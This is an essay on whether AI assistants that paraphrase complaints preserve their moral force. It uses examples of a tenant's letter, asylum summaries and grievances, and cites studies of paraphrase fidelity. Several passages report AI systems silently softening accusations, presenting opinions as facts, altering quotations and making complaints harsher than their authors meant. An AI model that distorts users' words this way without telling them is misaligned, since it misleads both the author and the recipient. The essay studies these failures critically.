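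Nussbaum's arguments don't justify a summary that hides the tenant's anger from the housing officer, either. If anger is always a mistake, Nussbaum has a reason to advise the tenant to give it up. Hiding the anger doesn't help the tenant do that, and it misleads the officer about her.

### Who has to sound calm

In a 1981 talk, published as "The Uses of Anger", the poet and essayist Audre Lorde described speaking angrily about racism at an academic conference. A white woman asked Lorde to say how she felt, but less harshly, because otherwise the woman couldn't hear it. Lorde wondered whether the woman was troubled by Lorde's manner or by the prospect that her own life might have to change.

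People now call this kind of response tone policing, which means criticising how someone complains instead of answering the complaint. The argument against it holds even if anger isn't useful. People who suffer more injustice have more to be angry about, so a rule that only calm complaints deserve an answer demands more self-control from them. Srinivasan notes that anger is more likely to backfire for people whom others already stereotype as violent or shrill. An official could read the same sentence as firm from one tenant and threatening from another. In *Political Anger*, Cherry (2022) urges philosophers to take seriously the burdens and injustices of telling people to moderate or give up their anger.

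Lorde also defended anger as a source of energy for change and a way for women to see their oppression more clearly. If she is right, a calmer letter may deprive the tenant of some of that energy or clarity even when it gets the flat repaired. Other writers think anger damages judgment and makes it harder for people to reason together. The same person could easily experience both these harms and the benefits Lorde described.

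An AI assistant might make the burden of staying calm in writing less unequal, because it should most help the people who find this hardest. Shin and colleagues make a similar case when they describe AI as an "equalizer". In their data, people who used AI tended to be those who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, and early use was concentrated in areas where more residents speak a language other than English at home. The researchers also suggest that disadvantaged people gained more from the tools than other users did, but these findings show only that they were using them.

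The reply is strong for an individual who needs money back from a bank. But the tool makes the demand for calm easier to meet without making it fairer. Institutions may become stricter once they assume that everyone can produce a polished letter, and a person who writes her own angry letter will then stand out more.

The argument against tone policing also has limits. Lorde was speaking to colleagues who had the power to change things. Many angry complaints reach people with much less power, such as a low-paid call-centre worker who had nothing to do with the problem. That worker has a good claim not to be shouted at, even by someone whose anger is apt.

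### Softening by choice and softening without notice

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, built a product called SoftVoice for such workers. It adjusts features of a caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, during the call so that the operator hears the same words in a calmer tone. SoftBank (2026) says it launched the service commercially on 2 February 2026, and Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) also reports that the service is available to companies. SoftBank developed it ahead of a rule that, from October 2026, is due to require Japanese employers to protect staff from abusive customers.

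In SoftBank's tests, the system reduced a measure of perceived anger by more than 30% and had no measurable harmful effect on call quality or on how long operators took. The tests don't show whether operators can still tell an urgent call from a routine one. A tenant may be shouting because water is leaking through the ceiling onto an electric heater. She would presumably say so, and the operator would still hear her words, but hearing her shout might have made the operator act faster.

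SoftVoice is nevertheless a much milder intervention than a paraphrase that changes "accuses" to "expresses concern". An operator who hears "You knew about the mould" in a gentle voice still knows that the caller is accusing the company. A company can therefore protect its staff from hostility without removing the accusation. The weakness of SoftVoice is that the company chooses the softening and the caller has no say. An on-screen notice that the caller is shouting would restore much of the lost information.

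Tools for separated parents usually let the writer decide whether to soften a message. OurFamilyWizard, a messaging service that some family courts recommend or require, has offered a feature called ToneMeter, which flags emotionally charged phrases before a parent sends a message. A father who has written "You are always late because you don't care about them" can change it to "You were late on the last three Fridays, and the children noticed," or send it unchanged. The revision drops a guess about the mother's motives and adds evidence. He could also change it to "Let's talk about Fridays," which drops the complaint, but he would know he had dropped it.

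Whether the tenant knows her letter has been softened makes a moral difference. If she reads the softer letter, understands what was removed and signs it, the letter says what she has decided to say. Perhaps she has to live in the building for another year and wants to stay on speaking terms with the landlord. An assistant should not overrule her. But if the assistant weakens the accusation without telling her, she hasn't made that decision, although the landlord will assume she has.

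The tenant has agreed only to the changes her request covers. "Make this more polite" clearly covers "heartless coward" and the capital letters, but not the claim that the landlord knew about the mould, because an accusation can be polite. "Make it less accusatory" permits the assistant to weaken the charge. "Make this better" doesn't specify whether it may, so an assistant that wants to soften her judgment should tell her what it proposes to change.

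Offering people a choice doesn't guarantee that they will think about it. In the group discussions that Huq and colleagues studied, participants could edit any AI suggestion before sending it, but they sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used unchanged. These were three-minute political chats, which don't call for much care, and someone complaining about her children's health may read more closely. Still, clicking "Accept" is weak evidence that a person noticed a missing accusation. A note such as "I removed the statement that he knew" would make the omission much harder to miss.

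Undisclosed AI help can also backfire on the author. Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility* describes a Cornell University study in which AI-assisted replies helped people get on better only as long as neither suspected the other of using AI. Shin and colleagues warn that companies may start to discount complaints that look AI-written. A landlord who recognises the assistant's style in "I wanted to reach out regarding some concerns" may conclude that the tenant doesn't care much.

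Recipients can have good reasons to soften what they read. A housing officer who receives abuse every day might ask an assistant to remove insults from incoming letters, and a tenant loses little if the officer never sees "heartless coward". But the officer's job is to deal with accusations, so the assistant has to leave those in. The officer also needs access to the original when the exact words matter.

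## Hard cases and how to check a paraphrase

An assistant can keep a judgment as its author wrote it, attribute it to the author, or soften it. The choice is harder when a faithful paraphrase might hurt somebody, or when the author asks for a change without saying how much to change. Here are five invented examples.

| Original | Kept | Attributed | Softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our treasurer, Daniel Marsh, stole £4,000 from the residents' fund." | Daniel Marsh, the treasurer, stole £4,000 of the residents' money. | A resident accuses the treasurer, Daniel Marsh, of stealing £4,000 from the residents' fund. | A resident has questions about how the residents' fund is run. |
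| "The filthy foreigners downstairs play music until three every night. People like that shouldn't live here." | The foreigners downstairs are filthy, play music until three every night and shouldn't live here. | A tenant complains that her neighbours play music until three every night. She calls them "filthy foreigners" and says that people like that shouldn't live here. | A tenant complains that her neighbours play music until three every night. |
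| "The army's campaign in the north is genocide." | The army is committing genocide in the north. | The speaker calls the army's campaign in the north genocide. | The speaker is critical of the army's campaign in the north. |
| "You lied to me about the deposit, you crook, and I want it back by Friday!" | You lied to me about the deposit. Please return it by Friday. | I believe that you lied to me about the deposit. Please return it by Friday. | There seems to have been a misunderstanding about my deposit, and I would be grateful for your help. |
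| "The police chief had my brother beaten to death for joining the opposition, and I am next." | The police chief had the applicant's brother beaten to death for joining the opposition, and she is next. | The applicant says that the police chief had her brother beaten to death for joining the opposition, and that she is next. | The applicant's brother died after trouble with the police, and she is afraid to go back. |

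### A named person and an unproved charge

If the assistant is summarising the resident's complaint for a committee, the attributed version is faithful. In the kept version, the assistant itself calls Marsh a thief, so that wording is right only if the resident wants help with a statement she will sign. The softened version hides the accusation from the people who should look at the accounts.

Even if the summary attributes the accusation to the resident, readers will connect Marsh's name with theft, and he may be innocent. The assistant can add that nobody has checked the accounts. It can also leave out the name if the reader doesn't need it. In a yearly report on complaints, it could write "A resident accused a committee member of stealing £4,000", which protects Marsh without making the charge less serious.

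Models sometimes drop an attribution and present an accusation as fact. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools questions about up to 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In most of these errors, the tools described documents in ways the text didn't support or presented opinions as facts, rather than inventing names or numbers. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a statement of fact about TikTok's dangers.

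NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, made errors in 2 of 15 answers (13%), while ChatGPT and Gemini made errors in 40%. These rates are rough because the sample was small and one person checked all the answers.

### Insults and hatred of a group

The noise complaint deserves an answer whoever made it, but the tenant also wants her neighbours gone because they are foreign. The attributed version reports both, while the softened version reports only the noise, which protects her reputation. If the housing officer later has to decide whether she is harassing the neighbours, the softened summary won't show her hostility towards them.

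The drawback of the attributed version is that the officer has to read the insult, and the neighbours may read it too if they ask to see the file. If the tenant had used a racial slur, the assistant could write "she uses a racial slur for them" without printing the word.

Removing a slur can also hurt its target. Suppose the neighbour writes that the tenant shouted a racial slur at him on the stairs. His complaint is about the slur, and paraphrasing it as "She spoke to me rudely" would leave out the racial abuse.

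Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Taboo for You?* that a model may soften derogatory language without being told to. They asked GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase more than 23,000 sentences containing slang, insults and slurs. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Of the originals they rated derogatory, 58.9% had paraphrases they rated informal or polite. In one example, a homophobic slur became "individual".

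The model refused outright only 232 times in about 70,000 paraphrases, so users would rarely get an obvious sign that it treated their words as objectionable. The raters judged how offensive each sentence was, so we can't tell from their ratings how many paraphrases lost an accusation.

Systems built to remove offensive language can also remove accusations. The model instructions in *Text Detoxification* (2025) include a sentence claiming that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay person, and give "The church is full of unrighteous people" as the approved rewrite. The original contains no slur or swear word, but the rewrite turns its specific charge of hypocrisy into a general insult.

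Some hateful sentences have no harmless equivalent. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes both a model and the human annotators of an earlier collection running into this problem. "People like that shouldn't live here" is probably one of these sentences, since little would remain without the hostility. A polite version would misrepresent the tenant, but an assistant can report the sentence as her view or decline to polish it.

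### "Genocide" and "murder"

The softened sentence about the army is true, but it would also be true of someone who only thinks the campaign costs too much. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so changing "genocide" to "mass killing" both softens the accusation and drops the claim about intent. "Calls it genocide" is accurate whether or not the speaker has the legal definition in mind.

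The attributed version does spread a grave charge that may be false. An assistant answering a general question about the war should also report the army's denial and any court findings. A summary of one speech needs at most a short note that the army denies the charge.

The same reasoning applies to "Abortion is murder". Repeating the sentence without attribution would present it as the assistant's own view, while a softer version such as "The writer opposes abortion" would omit the writer's reason, which is that abortion wrongfully kills a person. "The writer calls abortion murder" is faithful, though some readers will find even the reported word hurtful. An assistant that reports this word should also report "torture" when someone on the other side uses it to describe a ban on abortion. If it keeps one word and softens the other, it takes a side, although each paraphrase might look reasonable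 on its own.

A paraphrase also has to attribute a claim to whoever made it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers from four AI assistants. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini listed SVT among the critics who say he has undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported on such criticism.

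### "Make it more professional"

The kept version of the deposit message is faithful. It removes "you crook" and the exclamation mark but keeps the accusation that the landlord lied and the Friday deadline for payment. "I believe that you lied" is nearly as good, though it makes the tenant sound less certain than she was.

The softened version withdraws the accusation, because a misunderstanding may be nobody's fault. It also drops the deadline. If the dispute reaches a court, the landlord could produce a letter in which the tenant herself called it a misunderstanding.

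Keeping "lied" also has a drawback, because it means the landlord knew his statement was false. If the tenant can't show this, she might prefer "What you told me about the deposit was untrue", which allows for an honest mistake. The assistant can suggest this wording and explain the difference, but the tenant should choose.

"More professional" may be the closest phrase she could find. In *PersonaMail* (2026), participants wrote 24 emails for situations such as asking for a pay rise or ending a collaboration. They found it tiring to explain the tone they wanted, and several wanted help working it out before the model wrote anything.

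### A summary for someone who must decide

An official deciding an asylum claim needs the attributed version of the applicant's statement. Refugee law protects people who fear persecution for certain reasons, including their political opinions. The softened version leaves out the police chief, the killing and the political motive, so the official might mistake the case for a private quarrel. The kept version states as fact what the official has to decide. The attributed version adds a few words and leaves the official to answer the hard question of whether to believe her.

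The British government has tested summaries of this kind. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts. Specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before officials could use them, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

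*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Open Rights Group, objects that outsiders don't know whether the errors fell more heavily on particular nationalities or languages. The published percentages also don't separate softened accounts from other errors. A specialist who checked only for false statements could approve the softened version in the table, because everything in it is true.

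In *Asylum*, Norris (2026) answered as a Home Office minister that officials must read all the evidence in a case as well as the summary. This is a good safeguard if they have time.

### Seven things to check

A text's moral force depends on seven things, and a reviewer can check a paraphrase by asking a question about each. The reviewer first answers the questions from the original alone, writing "none" where it gives no answer, and then from the paraphrase alone, like a reader who has never seen the original. Each answer from the paraphrase scores 2 points if it matches the original answer, 1 if it is weaker or vaguer, and 0 if it is missing. The reviewer puts a plus sign next to anything new or stronger. Finally, the reviewer checks that a summary doesn't assert the author's judgment as the assistant's own.

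The first paraphrase of the tenant's letter was "The tenant expresses concern about mould in the property and requests a response." A better one is "The tenant accuses the landlord of cruelty for knowingly letting her children breathe mould, and demands an apology."

| What to check | Question | Answer in the letter | First paraphrase | Better paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Who did it? | The landlord | 0 | 2 |
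| Victim | Who suffered? | The tenant's children | 0 | 2 |
| Act | What did the agent do? | Let them breathe mould | 0 | 2 |
| Gravity | What makes it serious? | He knew, and it lasted two winters | 0 | 1 |
| Verdict | What does the author call it? | Cruelty | 0 | 2 |
| Demand | What should happen now? | He owes an apology | 1 | 2 |
| Speech act | What is the author doing? | Accusing him | 0 | 2 |
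| Total | | | 1 out of 14 | 13 out of 14 |

The better paraphrase has 18 words and the first has 13. Adding "for two winters" would bring the score to 14.

The total can be misleading, because a paraphrase that drops only the landlord would still score 12. Each zero therefore needs a reason, whatever the total. A contractor's list of damp rooms can score zero on nearly everything and still be good. An ethical argument may have no agent or victim, so a checker also needs to ask what reason the author gives.

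People will sometimes disagree about the answers. When Becker and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators decide whether passages used moral values to back a demand, their agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a smaller set of 150 passages, student assistants said yes to 23–24% and more experienced researchers to 38% on average. For an important letter, two people should score the paraphrase separately and then discuss their differences.

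### Letting a model do the checking

A housing association can't have two people check every summary, so it may want to use a model. The models that Becker and colleagues tested answered yes for 59% of the same 150 passages. They were also poor at marking the exact words that expressed a moral value, scoring at most 0.22 out of 1. But when they stated a passage's demand in a sentence, human raters gave them an average of 4.27 out of 5. This suggests asking a model to answer the seven questions in sentences instead of highlighting moral words.

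*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether models notice when a rewrite changes a claim. It used 80 passages, each with one small change, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four models judged whether each altered passage still had the same meaning, first with only that change and then after one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. In a third round, they judged the same reworded passages using a short checklist that covered certainty, frequency, scope and cause.

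| Judge | Wrongly approved the change alone | Wrongly approved it in a reworded passage | Wrongly approved it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when nothing else had changed. It approved the same change in a reworded passage, mentioning it as a minor shift. With the checklist, it rejected the reworded passage.

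An assistant that polishes a letter usually rewords most of it, and these judges did worst on text reworded that heavily. A checklist takes little effort and seems to help a lot, but none of the changes in the study concerned blame, so someone still has to test the seven questions in the same way. A checklist might also make a judge too strict. GLM 5.3 Flash, using Kaliutau's checklist, rejected 8 of 77 passages where only a heading had changed, and the study did not include good paraphrases of whole passages.

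Developers can also score summaries for what they lose and what they add. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) defines coverage as the share of one side's key points that a summary includes, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's key points that belong to that side. Suppose the tenant's letter has five key points: the landlord knew, he let the children breathe mould, it lasted two winters, it was cruel, and he owes an apology. A summary with three of these and an invented claim that he did it on purpose has a coverage of 3/5 and a faithfulness of 3/4. Softening lowers coverage, and exaggeration lowers faithfulness. A system can then write several summaries and keep the one that scores best.

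A summary can score well on coverage of opinions and still lose the author's attitude, so *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) uses a judge to score stance separately. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested models that are now old. Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo changed the framing of about 15% of the texts they summarised, and a much smaller model changed 34.5%. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so models can weaken praise as well as complaints.

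### Quoting the decisive words

The simplest way to preserve a verdict is to quote it, as in "The tenant calls this 'cruelty'". This fails if the model changes the words inside the quotation marks. The EBU and BBC found significant errors in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot.

One of these errors toned down a grievance. During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the union leader Sharon Graham said members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". Readers would have assumed the milder words were hers, so the false quotation was worse than an ordinary paraphrase.

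The journalists tested free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, and the assistants had to find their sources online, so errors may be rarer when the letter is already in the prompt. A simple program can also flag any quoted phrase that doesn't appear in the letter. It won't detect when the assistant attributes a real quotation to the wrong person, or quotes "cruelty" without explaining what was cruel.

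### Showing the author what changed

Many editing tools cross out deleted words in red and mark new ones in green. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes InkSync, a prototype that shows a model's edits this way. The display works well for a few edits, but when an assistant rewrites a whole letter, nearly everything is red or green, and the deletion of "knew" looks no more important than a new comma.

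*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) contrasts such displays with a method that matches passages by meaning and then marks what the editor deleted, replaced or added. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) proposes showing the operation behind a set of edits. If one formula changes 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation. For documents, it proposes showing the "rhetorical move", so the tenant might see "Changed an accusation to a request". The prototype handles only spreadsheets, and in a letter the model would have to recognise that it had removed an accusation before it could report the change.

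Writers may also accept wording that isn't really theirs. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The edits brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but the results still resembled AI writing more than the texts they had written alone. Yet the participants felt that the edited drafts represented them about as well as their own texts did. The study measured style, though, and people may notice a missing accusation more easily than an unfamiliar rhythm.

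### Asking first, or offering two versions

An assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking before it changes the tone. For the message about the deposit, it would only need to ask, "Do you want to keep the statement that he lied?" If it asked about every adjective, people would tire of the questions and soon click through them without reading. It should ask only when the request doesn't make clear whether to keep a charge, verdict or demand.

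A program can also point out where an edit might help and leave the wording to the writer. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a design that highlights words the writer may want to change and shows a hint when she moves the cursor over them. The tenant would see "you crook" highlighted and decide what to do about it. This takes more effort than accepting a finished letter, which is a drawback for someone who finds writing hard.

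Telling the model to preserve the author's voice is easy but works only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined AI rewrites of personal stories. With ordinary instructions, the rewrites had fewer clauses about events than the originals. Telling the model to preserve the voice prevented nearly all of that loss, but words such as "because" still became less common. A paraphrased complaint might therefore keep what happened but lose some of the author's explanation of why it was wrong.

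An assistant can also offer a faithful version and a neutral one side by side. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) contains two instructions that could serve as a template. One is to write a factual, neutral summary of how a news article treats a person or organisation, and the other is to write a summary that mirrors the article's slant. The second instruction is to reflect the slant "strongly" and make it explicit, which could exaggerate a mild criticism, so it would be safer to ask for the same strength as the original.

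Two versions take longer to read, and a busy official may read only the shorter one. The neutral version should therefore be labeled, for example with "This version omits the tenant's accusation", so that readers don't mistake it for the whole complaint.

### When the paraphrase is harsher

An employee writes, "My manager forgot to put my overtime through again. Could someone sort it out?" The assistant paraphrases this as "My manager has repeatedly and unlawfully withheld my overtime pay, and I demand immediate payment." This version would lose few points in the check but would get plus signs for the act, the verdict, the demand and the speech act. The employee reported a mistake and asked for help, but in the paraphrase she accuses her manager of breaking the law. That gives the manager a reason to defend himself, when he might otherwise have fixed the problem in five minutes.

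Employers' advisers report complaints like this. In *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, a survey of personnel managers by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, 52% said that AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve. They mentioned overly formal or legalistic language and a lack of personal context. Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, describes long, "legalised" documents that often contain little factual detail. WorkNest's *How to Manage AI Written Grievances From Your Employees* warns that AI can make a complaint sound more confrontational than its author intended.

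These sources advise employers, who may find any well-prepared complaint inconvenient, and the managers in the survey could only suspect AI use. Still, the sources plausibly describe how a complaint can become harsher and weaker at once. "A serious breach of statutory duty" sounds more severe than "He didn't pay me for the last two Saturdays in March", but it gives the employer much less to investigate.

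News summaries can become harsher too. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. One human-written summary said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model's summary of the article called it a "growing scandal". The larger models often framed events more than the human writers did, even in science and health news, where 31% of the human summaries had a slant.

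That comparison counts any slant, including slant caused by omission, so it doesn't measure how often models made a story harsher. Three older GPT models also did most of the labelling, and their labels agreed only fairly well with experts' judgments. The "scandal" example is still a good reason not to tell an assistant simply to write with more moral force. To strengthen the employee's email, the assistant should ask her which weeks' overtime is missing.
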